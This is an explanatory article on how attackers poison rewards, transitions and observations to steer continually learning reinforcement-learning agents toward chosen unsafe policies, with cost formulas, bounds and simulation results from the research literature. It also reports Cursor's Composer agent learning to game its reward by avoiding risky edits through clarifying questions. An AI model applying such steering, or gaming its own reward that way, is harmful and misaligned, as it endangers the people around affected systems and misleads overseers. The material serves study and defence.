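# How attackers steer reinforcement-learning agents that keep adapting, and how to prevent and test for it

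## Agents that keep learning after deployment, and who can influence what they learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical score, called the reward, for what follows. Everything the agent interacts with is its environment. Engineers usually train an agent, often in simulation, and then deploy it with its behaviour fixed. Some agents keep learning after deployment, so their later behaviour depends on what they experience, and outsiders such as customers, competitors and users control part of that experience. An outsider who manipulates it well enough can lead the agent, without changing its code, to behave in ways that its developers never tested and would not have released.

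### The learning loop

One example is the system that the US ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to decide which driver picks up which rider, described in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023). The paper models each driver separately. The state is the driver's position, the time of day, and nearby supply and demand. An action is to serve a particular request or to stay idle for a moment. The reward is the fare, or zero for idling. The transition is the step to the next state, which after a trip has the driver at the rider's destination. The policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

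The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. In the paper's illustration, two drivers log on in Oakland at 7 am, one goes on to earn $300 and the other $150, and the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225. The action value or Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected total reward given that the agent takes action a first. An agent that knew the true Q-values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. The policy in a state changes when a different action gets the highest Q-value there, so anyone who wants different behaviour has to change the ranking.

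No agent starts with the true values, so it estimates them and corrects the estimates as results come in. After each trip Lyft's system applies this update, given here in its simplest form:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γᵈ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the fare, s′ the destination and d the length of the trip. The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later money count for less, and the learning rate α sets how far one trip moves the estimate. The bracket is the difference between what the trip turned out to be worth and the system's earlier estimate. Suppose, using invented figures for simplicity, that γ is 1, α is 0.1, the Oakland estimate is $225 and the value of arriving in San Francisco is $200. A $45 ride from Oakland to San Francisco gives a bracket of 45 + 200 − 225 = 20, which raises the Oakland estimate to $227.

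Every few seconds, the system uses its current estimates to weigh the possible pairs of riders and drivers, then picks the assignment with the highest total weight. Changes in the estimates therefore change its decisions without anyone intervening. Many states in the real system have too few trips to support their own estimates, so Lyft's engineers store values for overlapping factors such as map cells and time slots. As a result, one trip also changes the estimates for neighbouring places.

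In online learning, the agent updates from each new result while it works. Earlier ride-matching systems learned offline. Their operators trained them on a fixed set of past data, deployed them for an extended time (a week, for example), then collected new data and repeated the process.

In learning theory, regret is the reward a learner has lost so far compared with always following the best policy. If the best matching would have earned a city's drivers $10,000 in an evening and the learning system earned them $9,400, its regret for the evening is $600. A no-regret learner has an average regret per step that tends to zero. This is a desirable property, but it also makes the learner predictable, because its performance approaches that of the best policy in the environment it experiences, even if someone has altered that environment.

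### Frozen and adapting agents

An adapting agent keeps changing its policy after deployment, whereas a frozen policy always responds to a given state in the same way. The changes can come from updates to a neural network's weights, adjustments to control parameters, or stored context, such as a record of past interactions that the agent uses in its next decision.

Most agents stop learning once they are deployed. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their examples include AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and the controllers that have flown stratospheric balloons and run tokamaks, the machines that confine plasma for fusion research. They think the practice should change wherever a reward signal still reaches the agent after deployment, a condition they call measurable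 deployment.

The argument for continual learning starts from a definition by Abel and colleagues: a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning. A checkers engine that has solved the game gains nothing from further learning. Most real settings are too large to solve completely, because no policy that the agent can represent, or learn with the available data and computing power, is best in every situation it will meet. Real settings also change. The agent's own actions alter them (recommendations change people's tastes, for example), hardware ages, markets shift, operators revise their goals, and situations arise that were absent from training. An agent that has stopped learning gets worse under these conditions until someone retrains it, and then the decline begins again. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated pendulum with a rusting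 joint. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while the continual learner maintains its performance.

Two production cases are Lyft and Cursor Tab, the feature of the Cursor code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. The Cursor team releases a version of the model, records which suggestions users accept, updates the weights and releases again. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Rounds are short because the team uses a policy-gradient method, which makes actions that earned high reward more probable and needs data from the current version of the policy.

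In the Cursor team's simplified reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, so the best policy is to show one only when p is above 25%. The reward depends entirely on how users respond to suggestions, so every user contributes a small part of the training signal. At 400 million requests a day, a two-hour round covers about 33 million. One user's share of those is tiny, though it may be much larger among requests involving a rare programming language or an unusual kind of project.

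The reported gains are real, but they don't show how much continued learning contributed. Cursor's new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft switched its algorithm on and off across its markets, in blocks of more than four hours because most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch. Requests for which it had no driver fell by 13%, and Lyft estimated the added revenue at over $30 million a year. Both companies compared the new system with their previous one, and neither reports a trial against a policy trained by the same method and then frozen.

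Cursor has nevertheless extended this approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes releasing a new version as often as every five hours, once it passes a set of tests. The post also reports two faults. Because the pipeline originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, the model was not penalized for making them on hard tasks and learned to do so. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. The team caught this second fault through monitoring and changed the reward. Both faults arose without an attacker, from flaws in how the pipeline turned user interactions into reward.

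Behdin and colleagues consider the objection that it would be safer to freeze policies, since a fixed policy can be tested exhaustively before release. They reply that a fixed policy either degrades as the world changes or depends on human intervention, and that both carry risks. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can switch on when the learner misbehaves. This is a persuasive answer to accidental drift, but it does not address deliberate steering, because the paper limits its position to cases where a reward signal exists "and can be trusted", and an attacker works by making that condition false.

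Freezing an agent also protects it less than it appears to, because periodic retraining is a learning rule too, as the same paper acknowledges. If an operator retrains a frozen agent every month on its own logs, the agent is still adapting, only slowly. It is open to the same manipulation, but someone can inspect the data before each update.

### Evasion and poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) separates attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning happens during training, when the attacker controls some of the data or the model itself. Evasion happens after deployment, when the attacker alters the inputs of a finished model. One of the taxonomy's evasion examples is a road sign that a vision system misreads because it has black and white stickers on it. The system reads the sign correctly again once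 the stickers are removed.

Classifying attacks by whether they occur in training or deployment does not work for an adapting agent, because the agent also trains on what it encounters in deployment. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) makes a more useful distinction in a short survey of earlier attacks. Some attacks modify the learning signals to mislead the learned policy, and others perturb observations to cause harmful actions at decision time. By this distinction, poisoning manipulates what an agent learns from, so that the policy itself changes. Evasion manipulates a fixed policy's inputs, so that it acts wrongly while the manipulation lasts. In an adapting agent, one false input can do both, by misleading the present action and, through the update that follows, shifting later ones.

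Poisoning outlasts the attacker's presence because the agent stores its effect. Return to the Oakland example and suppose that accomplices make the recorded fare $145 instead of $45. After ten such trips the estimate stands at about $303, where ten honest trips would have left it at $238. The accomplices now leave. Ten honest trips later the estimate is still about $265, and in the meantime the system has favoured trips that end in Oakland, since it overrates the position of a driver who arrives there. (The figures follow from the update rule with the invented numbers above, and they describe no real attack.)

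In this case continued learning slowly repairs the damage, but only because trips from Oakland continue. If poisoned data have made a good action look bad, the agent may stop choosing it and gather no evidence to correct the estimate, so the error can persist indefinitely. In agents that adapt through stored context, the false data remain in the record of interactions instead. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies an attacker who corrupts rewards at test time, while the agent is using that record to adapt to a task. The false entries can influence behaviour for as long as they stay in the record.

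### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker can do and is trying to achieve. For an adapting agent, it has to specify the attacker's channel, knowledge, budget and goal.

A deployed agent's local environment is the part of the world from which that agent gets its observations, rewards and next states. The channel is the part of this environment that the attacker controls. The examples below are hypothetical.

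| Channel | What the attacker changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The score that follows an action | Accomplices pay inflated fares on trips from one district |
| Dynamics | What state an action leads to | A blocked road makes certain trips end late or elsewhere |
| Observations | What the agent perceives of the state | False GPS signals place drivers where there are none |
| Other agents | The behaviour of parties that the agent meets | A group of drivers goes offline at the same moment |
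| User feedback | Judgements that the operator converts into reward | Users accept bad code suggestions and reject good ones |

The last channel is a special case of the first, but it has its own row because the attacker needs only an ordinary account. Feedback attacks on language models depend on this. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) also distinguishes between changing individual rewards or states as the learner receives them and changing the environment's underlying rules for reward and transition. It counts interference with the agent's actions as another attack channel.

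According to the 2020 paper, most work with guaranteed results on steering a policy assumes an omniscient attacker. The paper adds two more realistic attackers. A monitoring attacker resembles NIST's white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model. A tapping attacker sees only the stream of observations and doesn't know the learner's parameters, which is close to NIST's black-box case. Results for omniscient attackers remain useful because a defence that withstands them also withstands weaker ones, but an attack that requires omniscience is weak evidence of danger in practice.

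The attack cost is the total size of the attacker's changes, C = Σₜ |δₜ|, where δₜ is the change at step t. The attack budget B is the maximum allowed value of C. Researchers sometimes cap the size of each change instead, which keeps every change hard to notice but lets the total grow without bound. The paper on in-context learning lets the attacker corrupt the reward the agent observes in only a fraction ε of steps, and also penalizes the attacker for exceeding a budget. Figures under different kinds of limit can't be converted into one another without further assumptions, so an attack described as "small" in one experiment may be large by the measure used in another.

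An attacker may want the agent to earn less reward, no matter how (an untargeted attack), or to adopt a particular policy (a targeted attack). Targeted attacks are usually more worrying for safety because the target policy can match the original almost everywhere and differ only in a few situations that matter. Average performance would then barely change, so an operator who monitors only the average would not notice the attack.

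### When an adapted policy counts as unsafe

A large change in policy doesn't prove that an agent has been attacked. Lyft's estimates of driver value in Miami rose well above the previous week's on New Year's Eve, when demand increased and drivers were scarce, and fell again in the last two days of that week. The system was working as intended. A sharp fall in reward doesn't prove danger either, since an agent can perform badly without harming anyone.

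The test therefore has to come from outside the learning process, as a safety specification that someone writes beforehand. The simplest specification lists forbidden pairs of states and actions. For a delivery drone, one entry might forbid any action that continues forward flight when a person is within five metres ahead. A policy violates the specification if it picks a forbidden action in a state it can actually reach. If a policy chooses among actions at random, the specification also has to state what probability of a forbidden action is tolerated. An unsafe adapted policy is one that the agent reaches by adaptation and that violates the specification.

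The definition leaves out how the agent learned its policy. Bad luck or a badly designed reward can produce the same policy as an attacker, and the cause makes no difference to the person in front of the drone. The cause does matter for testing, because random disturbances may almost never produce the particular sequence of experiences that leads to the forbidden action, while an attacker looks for that sequence.

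### From policy teaching to policy induction

The mathematics of steering an agent was first developed for benign purposes. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) considers an interested party who depends on an agent's behaviour but cannot command it, such as a teacher who wants a student to study well and has a limited supply of gold stars. In the model, the agent has a reward R(s) for each state, the interested party adds an incentive Δ(s), and the agent then follows the best policy for R + Δ. Incentives cannot be negative, which rules out punishment, and their expected discounted total cannot exceed a fixed limit.

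Two features of this work carry over directly to attacks. The first is a margin between actions. If the desired action only ties with another, the agent may pick the other, so Zhang and Parkes allow for a condition that the desired action's Q-value must exceed every alternative's by at least a small amount ε. The second is the difficulty of the problem, which depends on whether the policy is chosen in advance. Finding the most valuable policy that a limited incentive can induce is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every instance quickly. Zhang and Parkes show this by translating the knapsack problem, in which one packs the most valuable items under a weight limit, into a policy-teaching problem. Inducing one policy chosen in advance, as a targeted attacker usually wants to do, is much easier. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) presents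 a linear program for it, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently even at large sizes.

The interested party also doesn't need to know the agent's reward at the outset. In a procedure described by Zhang and Parkes, the party guesses a reward consistent with the agent's behaviour, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, and rules out the guesses that the agent's response contradicts. They prove that the number of rounds is bounded, and it was small in experiments on problems of up to 20 states and 5 actions. However, the agent in this model is simpler than a real learner, which would have to discover by trial and error that the incentives exist instead of computing its best policy at once.

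Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, attacked a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values from raw input, while it learned to play the video game Pong from screen images. The attacker could change the pixels in each image by less than a set amount, but could not alter the score, the network or its code. The attacker knew the input format, the reward function and roughly how often the network refreshed the copy of itself used to compute learning targets.

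Before the attack, Behzadan and Munir trained an adversarial policy to lose at Pong. Then, while the victim learned, they trained a replica of it on the same observations. At each step, they found the action the adversarial policy would take in the next state, computed a pixel change that made the replica rate that action highest, and showed the victim the altered image. Deep Q-learning moves its estimate of the current action's value towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Altering the image of the next state therefore corrupts this sum, even when the reward is genuine.

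The replica was an adequate substitute, since more than 70% of the pixel changes computed against one network also worked on a second network trained on the same experience. The attacked agent's score quickly fell below that of an undisturbed agent, and it kept losing. Losing at Pong violates no safety specification. Behzadan and Munir warn that the same approach could turn an autonomous drone's obstacle avoidance into a means of causing deliberate collisions, but they did not test this.

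Behzadan and Munir's experiment also doesn't show whether the attack was poisoning in the strict sense. The pixel changes continued at every observation, so the losses could come from a corrupted policy, from an agent being deceived at each move, or from both. They report no run in which they stopped the interference and let the trained agent keep playing, a test that would have separated the two explanations.

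## How altered rewards and dynamics make an unsafe policy look best

Behzadan and Munir's attacker had to alter the agent's view of the game at every step. An attacker who controls rewards or dynamics can instead create an environment in which the unsafe policy earns the most reward, so that an agent working as designed will learn it. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) shows how to find the smallest changes that create such an environment, and how much an attacker must change when the agent is still learning. It extends a conference paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), in which the attacker could change rewards or transitions but not both at once.

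### The attacker's optimisation problem

The framework covers environments with finite sets of states S and actions A. R(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, and P(s, a, s′) is the chance that the action leads to s′. Each policy π has a score ρ. For an agent that maximises its long-run average, the score is the average reward per step:

ρ(π) = Σₛ μ(s) R(s, π(s))

Here μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s while following π. The same formula covers agents that discount later rewards, but μ then gives more weight to earlier visits.

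The attacker replaces R and P with altered versions R̂ and P̂. The attack succeeds if the target policy π† beats every other policy π in the altered environment by at least the margin ε:

ρ̂(π†) ≥ ρ̂(π) + ε

Many altered environments meet this condition, and the attacker wants the one closest to the original. The price of altering one state-action pair is

C_r |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p Σ |P̂(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′)|

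where the sum runs over next states s′, and the weights C_r and C_p express how costly it is to tamper with rewards and with transitions. The attacker can then minimise the sum of these prices, or the largest of them if the aim is that no single change should stand out. One further constraint requires every possible transition to keep at least a small fixed fraction of its original probability, so that the agent can still reach every state.

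Nothing in the problem refers to safety, so the target can be any policy that picks one action per state, safe or unsafe.

### Why it is enough to check the neighbours

The margin condition, as stated, compares the target policy with all |A|^|S| − 1 other policies. With two actions per state, that means 511 comparisons for nine states and about 10³⁰ for 100 states. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the attacker only needs to check the target's neighbours, the policies that differ from it in exactly one state. There are |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours, which is 9 for nine states and 100 for 100 states.

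The proof assumes that the target beats each neighbour by ε. The target is then the only best policy, because a policy that gets worse with every single-state change can't be improved by combining several changes. A rival that differs from the target in, say, five states is therefore not the best policy, and it would do better by switching to the target's action in at least one of those states. After that switch, the rival differs in four states and scores no lower than before. Repeating the step eventually produces a policy that differs in only one state. That policy is a neighbour, so it scores at least ε below the target. The original rival scored no higher than this neighbour, so it also scores at least ε below the target.

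A related identity converts the margin into Q-values. If a neighbour takes action a in state s, then

ρ(π†) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) × [V(s) − Q(s, a)]

where μ(s) is the share of time the neighbour spends in s, and V and Q are the values under the target policy. To secure a margin of ε, the attacker has to hold the alternative's Q-value below the target's value by ε/μ(s). If the agent spends 1% of its time in a state, even a margin of 0.01 requires a gap of 1. Making an agent misbehave in a rare situation therefore takes a larger falsification each time, although the attacker has to make it less often.

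### Why changing both can be cheaper

An action becomes less attractive if it pays less or if it leads somewhere worse. Cutting its reward by one unit lowers its Q-value by one unit, at a price of C_r. The attacker can also move some probability x from a good next state to the worst one. This lowers the Q-value by γx times the difference in value between the two states and costs 2C_p x, because one probability falls by x and another rises by x. Changing transitions is the better buy whenever

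γ C_r (V(s′) − V_min) > 2 C_p

where V_min is the value of the worst state. The bargain runs out, however. The attacker reroutes the most valuable next state first, and once that probability is used up, the remaining next states may be too close in value to the worst one to be worth rerouting. At that point it is cheaper to finish the job by cutting the reward.

As an illustration with invented figures, let γ be approximately 1, C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, and suppose the attacker must lower an action's Q-value by 1.0. The action leads to a charging station with probability 0.2 and to a corridor with probability 0.8. The charging station is worth 4 more than the worst state, and the corridor 0.4 more. Cutting the reward alone costs 3.0. Rerouting all the arrivals at the charging station costs 0.4 and lowers the Q-value by 0.8. To remove the other 0.2 by rerouting, the attacker has to move a probability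 of 0.5 away from the corridor, for another 1.0, which makes 1.4 in total. Removing it by cutting the reward costs 0.6, so the combined attack costs only 1.0. (The calculation ignores the small probability that each transition must keep, and the effect of rerouting on how much time the agent spends in each state.)

Rakhsha and colleagues show in the conference version that changing rewards alone can always make the target policy best if nothing limits how low a reward can go. The attacker can keep cutting the rewards of the alternatives until they score worse than the target policy. Changing transitions alone sometimes fails. If every state gives nearly the same reward, sending the agent elsewhere makes almost no difference to its score, so no rerouting can produce the required margin. Where transition attacks do work, the construction in the conference version redirects unwanted actions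 towards a sink, the state with the lowest value under the target policy.

### From planners to learners

So far the victim has been a planner, which computes its best policy at once, like the agent in Zhang and Parkes's model. Against an adapting agent, the attacker has to falsify results as they arrive. Each time the agent acts, the attacker replaces the real reward and next state with ones that follow R̂ and P̂. The attack cost now depends on how often the agent takes the actions whose results the attacker falsifies.

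This changes which attack requires the least tampering. An agent that the attacker has steered takes the target actions almost all the time. If the attacker has made those actions look better than they are, it must falsify another result each time the agent takes one, so the total tampering grows in proportion to time. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore require the attacker to leave the rewards and transitions of the target actions unchanged. The attacker only makes the alternatives worse, and tampers only when the agent tries one.

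For attacks on rewards, the cheapest solution under this constraint has a simple form. For each action a that the target policy does not take in s,

R̂(s, a) = R(s, a) − max(0, Q(s, a) − V(s) + ε/μ(s))

The attacker leaves an alternative action's reward unchanged if the action is already bad enough, and lowers the rewards of the others only as far as needed. The constraint also makes the computation much easier. Because the target policy's transitions no longer change, the attacker can compute that policy's values in advance. The problem is then convex, so standard methods solve it reliably, and it splits into a separate small problem for each alternative action in each state. Without the constraint, the joint problem is non-convex and hard to solve in general.

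Every departure from the target policy costs the agent reward in the altered environment, so an agent with low regret cannot depart from it often. Over T steps,

expected deviations ≤ (μ_max / ε) × (expected regret + 2 V_max)

Regret here is measured in the altered environment. μ_max is the largest share of time that any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target, and V_max is the largest magnitude of any state's value, measured relative to the average reward. Neither grows with T. When the attacker adds up the sizes of all changes, the expected total is at most this number multiplied by the size of the largest single change. For agents that discount later rewards, the number of clearly suboptimal steps replaces regret.

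For a no-regret learner, both the share of steps on which it deviates and the attack cost per step therefore tend to zero. The bound also shrinks as the learner improves. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* that the learner's efficiency will "backfire" on it under attack.

### A robot with two routes

Suppose a robot repeatedly chooses between a safe route with a reward of 1.0 and an unsafe route with a reward of 0.6. The attacker makes the safe route's reward appear to be 0.5 and leaves the unsafe route's unchanged, so the unsafe route looks better by a margin of 0.1. There is only one state, so μ_max is 1, V_max is 0, and the bound reduces to regret divided by 0.1. If the robot's regret in the manipulated environment is √T, the figures are as follows.

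| Choices (T) | Regret (√T) | Safe trips, at most | Share of all trips | Attack cost, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1% | 5,000 |

The attacker lowers the reward by 0.5 on each safe trip. Over a hundred times as many choices, the total reduction is only ten times as large, so the average reduction per choice falls from 0.05 to 0.005.

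An attacker could produce the same margin by leaving the safe route's reward at 1.0 and making the unsafe route's reward appear to be 1.1. The robot would learn the same behaviour, but the attacker would have to add 0.5 on every unsafe trip. Over a million choices, the robot would make at least 990,000 unsafe trips, so the added reward would total at least 495,000. Making the safe route look worse instead takes about a hundredth as much total change in reward.

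The robot's own records show little sign of the attack. After a million choices, at least 99% of its logged rewards are genuine, because unsafe trips really do earn a reward of 0.6. Its regret appears to be 1,000, but compared with the true rewards, it has lost 0.4 on each unsafe trip, or at least 396,000 in total. A random sample would contain mostly trips with genuine rewards, so an auditor would learn more from the few trips on which the robot tried the action it has since abandoned.

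In this example, a better learner can be steered with less change to its rewards, and the relation is exact because each safe trip adds 0.1 to the regret. A slower learner whose regret grows as T^(2/3) would have a regret of 10,000 after a million choices. It would take the safe route 100,000 times, and the attacker would have to change its rewards by a total of 50,000, ten times as much as before. In larger problems the formula gives only an upper limit, so a lower regret guarantees that a smaller change is enough, but a high regret doesn't prove that a large change is needed. The comparison applies only to agents that learn, since false rewards would not move a robot that had stopped learning off the safe route.

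The attacker can also choose the margin. If the safe route appears to give a reward of 0.2, the margin rises to 0.4, and the attacker must change the reward by 0.8 on each safe trip. As long as regret stays at √T, the robot then makes at most 250 safe trips in 10,000, and the changes total at most 200, compared with 500 before. A larger margin reduces the total change because the robot stops trying the safe route sooner. However, each false reward is further from the truth, so a check on individual rewards is more likely to catch it.

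### What happened in simulation

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on two small tasks. The first is a chain of four states with two actions, left and right. An action works as intended with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. Two states give a reward of 0.5, one gives −0.5, and the researchers varied the reward of the remaining state between −5 and 5. The target policy is to go right in every state. The second task is a navigation problem with nine states, two actions in each, and the same chance of a random move. Three states give a reward of −2.5, two give 1.0, three give 0, and the researchers again varied the reward of the remaining state. In both tasks the true reward depends only on the state, so an action affects reward only through the state it leads to.

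They began with planning agents, using a discount factor of 0.99 and weights of C_r = 3 and C_p = 1, and measured an attack's size by its largest change to any one state-action pair. Attacks that could change rewards succeeded at every margin from 0 to 1, though their size grew with the margin. In the chain, attacks on transitions alone became infeasible above a margin of 0.75. Rakhsha and colleagues put the limit for the same chain at 0.85 in the conference version, which used agents that maximise average reward. They searched for transition attacks with an approximate method, so neither number is a proven boundary. Attacks that changed both rewards and transitions were much smaller than attacks that changed only one.

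Against these planners, the joint attack needed considerably larger changes when it left the target actions untouched. A planner receives the altered environment only once, so the attacker has no repeated changes to avoid, and it loses the option of making the target actions look better.

The order reversed for the learning agents. The researchers fixed the margin at 0.1 and the varied reward at −2.5, and averaged results over 20 runs. One agent used UCRL, an algorithm that keeps a range of plausible values for each reward and transition and acts as if the most favourable combination were true. The other used Q-learning with a constant exploration parameter of 0.001, so it never entirely stopped trying other actions. The attacker did not know which algorithm it faced. In both tasks, the attack that left target actions alone made the agents follow the target policy at low cost, while the cost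 of the unrestricted attack grew linearly with time.

As the theory predicts, the share of deviating steps and the average attack cost kept falling with UCRL but levelled off with Q-learning. The Q-learning agent explores at a constant rate, so it keeps returning to the worsened actions, and the attacker has to falsify the result each time. Constant exploration raises the attack cost somewhat in the long run, but here it did not prevent the agent from adopting the target policy.

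The simulations are important because the formal guarantee is weak over realistic periods. The regret bound that the paper quotes for UCRL is

34 D |S| √(|A| T log(T/δ))

where D, the diameter, measures how long it takes to travel between the two states that are furthest apart, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. With four states, two actions, a million steps, a 5% chance of failure and D at its minimum of 1, the formula allows a regret of about 790,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible regret is only a million. Dividing 790,000 by a margin of 0.1 gives a limit on deviations far above the number of steps. So the theory proves that the agent will eventually follow the target policy, and the simulations show that it can happen much sooner than the proof requires. The √T in the robot example is likewise an assumption about how well the robot learns, much more favourable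 than what this bound guarantees.

The two tasks have only four and nine states, and neither has a safety specification. Rakhsha and colleagues also note that their experiments do not show which kinds of learning algorithm are most vulnerable. Computing time was not an obstacle at this scale. On a chain of 100 states, the joint attack took 1.3 seconds to compute when it left the target actions unchanged and 273 seconds when it was unrestricted.

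### What the attacker has to know

The framework assumes that the attacker knows every true reward and transition probability, can list all the states, and can falsify any result before the agent receives it. People who can only rearrange the agent's surroundings or interact with it have much less control. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* objects that an attacker might know a small environment completely but could hardly know a large one. The mathematics also assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state. This excludes irreversible accidents, since a robot that wrecks itself on the unsafe route can't visit other states afterward. However, the only thing the attacker needs to know about the agent is that it learns well.

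Later work removes the attacker's need to know the environment in advance. In the 2021 paper, Rakhsha and colleagues consider a series of agents, such as autopilots or personal assistants, that learn the same task one after another. Their attack, called U2, uses the first few agents to gather information about the environment. It replaces each of their rewards with 0 or 1, chosen by a fair coin toss regardless of what they do. All actions are then equally good, but a competent learner can establish this only by trying each one many times. If it neglected one action, it couldn't tell the coin-toss environment from one in which that action was slightly better, and it would sometimes settle on a bad policy. As these agents explore, the attacker records where each action leads and the reward it would have earned without the attack.

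After this phase the attacker has a range of plausible environments. U2 computes a reward change that makes the target policy best in all of them, again leaving the rewards for the target actions unchanged, and applies it to every remaining agent. The attacker's cost for each deviating step is provably at most a chosen amount m higher than if the attacker had known the environment from the start. Halving m roughly quadruples the number of scouts required in the bound. The cost of scouting, averaged over all the agents, tends to zero as the series gets longer.

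This result makes an attacker's ignorance of the environment a weak defence for a large fleet. However, an operator would probably notice U2, because agents rewarded by coin toss learn nothing useful. The paper also describes a quieter option, in which the attacker skips the scouting and watches other agents learn normally. The attacker must then have seen every action in every state, but agents that learn normally seldom repeat actions that turned out badly. The paper's evidence is also theoretical and assumes a finite number of states.

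*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* (Li, Zhang and Wu, 2024) describes an attack that needs no separate scouting phase. The attacker intercepts each record of the agent's experience and may change the reward and the next state before the agent learns from it. The attacker knows which states each action can lead to, but not the transition probabilities or the learning algorithm. To falsify a transition, the attacker replaces the true next state, with some probability, by one chosen at random from those possible states. The false data therefore never include an impossible move, but the attacker can only mix random transitions into the true dynamics, not redesign them freely. As records arrive, the attacker adjusts the false rewards and replacement probabilities, balancing small changes against the required gap between the target action's Q-value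 and the others.

They tested it on one maze with a Q-learning agent and repeated the run five times. The agent stays where it is with probability 0.7 whichever action it chooses. Each move costs 1, entering a grey square costs 5, and reaching the exit earns 10. Without the attack, the agent avoids the grey squares by turning right at the start. The attacker's target policy goes down and crosses them. By the end of the attack, the agent had learned to go down, and its Q-value for that move was 1.0 above the alternatives, the gap the attacker had set.

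Two features of the experiment make this result less alarming. First, the agent received one record for each action in each state at every round, so the test did not depend on the agent's exploration. Second, the attacker raised the reward for going down as well as lowering the reward for going right. By the argument about target actions, such an attacker would have to keep changing rewards for as long as the agent followed the target policy. Li and colleagues minimise the size of the changes, not their total over time, so their result does not show that the total stays small. They leave for future work the question of whether the method always converges.

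Robots and vehicles usually have continuous states, such as positions and speeds, which no attacker can list one by one. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) presents an attack for this case that requires no knowledge of the environment or of the agent's algorithm and neural network. According to Li and colleagues, the attack adjusts each action's reward based on how close the action is to the target action. Li and colleagues call both this method and U2 heuristic, but the label hardly fits U2, which has a proven limit on how much it changes rewards. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) also have the attacker leave rewards for target actions unchanged, but they find that in some environments no attack can succeed with only limited changes to rewards. Their evidence for attackers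 who start without knowledge of the environment is mainly experimental.

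## When such steering is possible and when it is not

Rakhsha and colleagues found that an attacker who changes only rewards can always make the target policy best if there is no limit on how low a reward can go. In practice, rewards are usually limited. For example, a customer rating has a minimum and a maximum, and an operator can discard rewards outside the normal range. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) work out what an attacker can do to a Q-learning agent when each change to a reward is capped at Δ. They don't limit the number of changes, so the total change can grow for as long as the agent learns.

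### Thresholds on the size of each change

Because of discounting, adding Δ to every reward forever is worth Δ/(1 − γ) in total. Zhang and colleagues prove that no sequence of changes can do more than this in the long run. Eventually, every Q-value that the agent holds stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of the true one. The most an attacker can do is push the best action's value down by that amount and a rival's value up by the same amount. The rival therefore can't overtake if

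Δ < (1 − γ) × gap / 2

where the gap is the true difference between the two Q-values. If Δ is below this level for the smallest gap in any state, the agent ends up with the truly best policy whatever the attacker does. Ruling out one particular target policy is easier, because Δ only has to be below the level set by the largest gap that the attacker must close. The agent may then fail to settle on the best policy, but the attacker can't hold it to the target.

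An attack certainly works if Δ is above (1 + γ) × gap / 2, where the gap is again the largest one the attacker must close. The attacker computes the rewards that would raise the Q-values of the target actions by Δ/(1 + γ) and lower those of their rivals by the same amount. None of these rewards differs from the true one by more than Δ.

The paper's running example is a row of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −0.1, reaching the goal adds 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the best policy is always to move right. The target policy differs only in the left-most square, where the agent should move left into the wall. From that square, moving right is worth 0.3851 and hitting the wall first is worth 0.2466, a gap of 0.1385. No attack can enforce the target policy if Δ is below 0.0069, and some attack certainly can if Δ is above 0.132.

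The upper threshold is (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the lower one, which is 19 times here and 199 times for an agent with a γ of 0.99. The theory doesn't establish whether an attack can succeed when the cap is between the two thresholds. In simulation, attacks worked at a cap of 0.1, so the upper threshold is higher than necessary.

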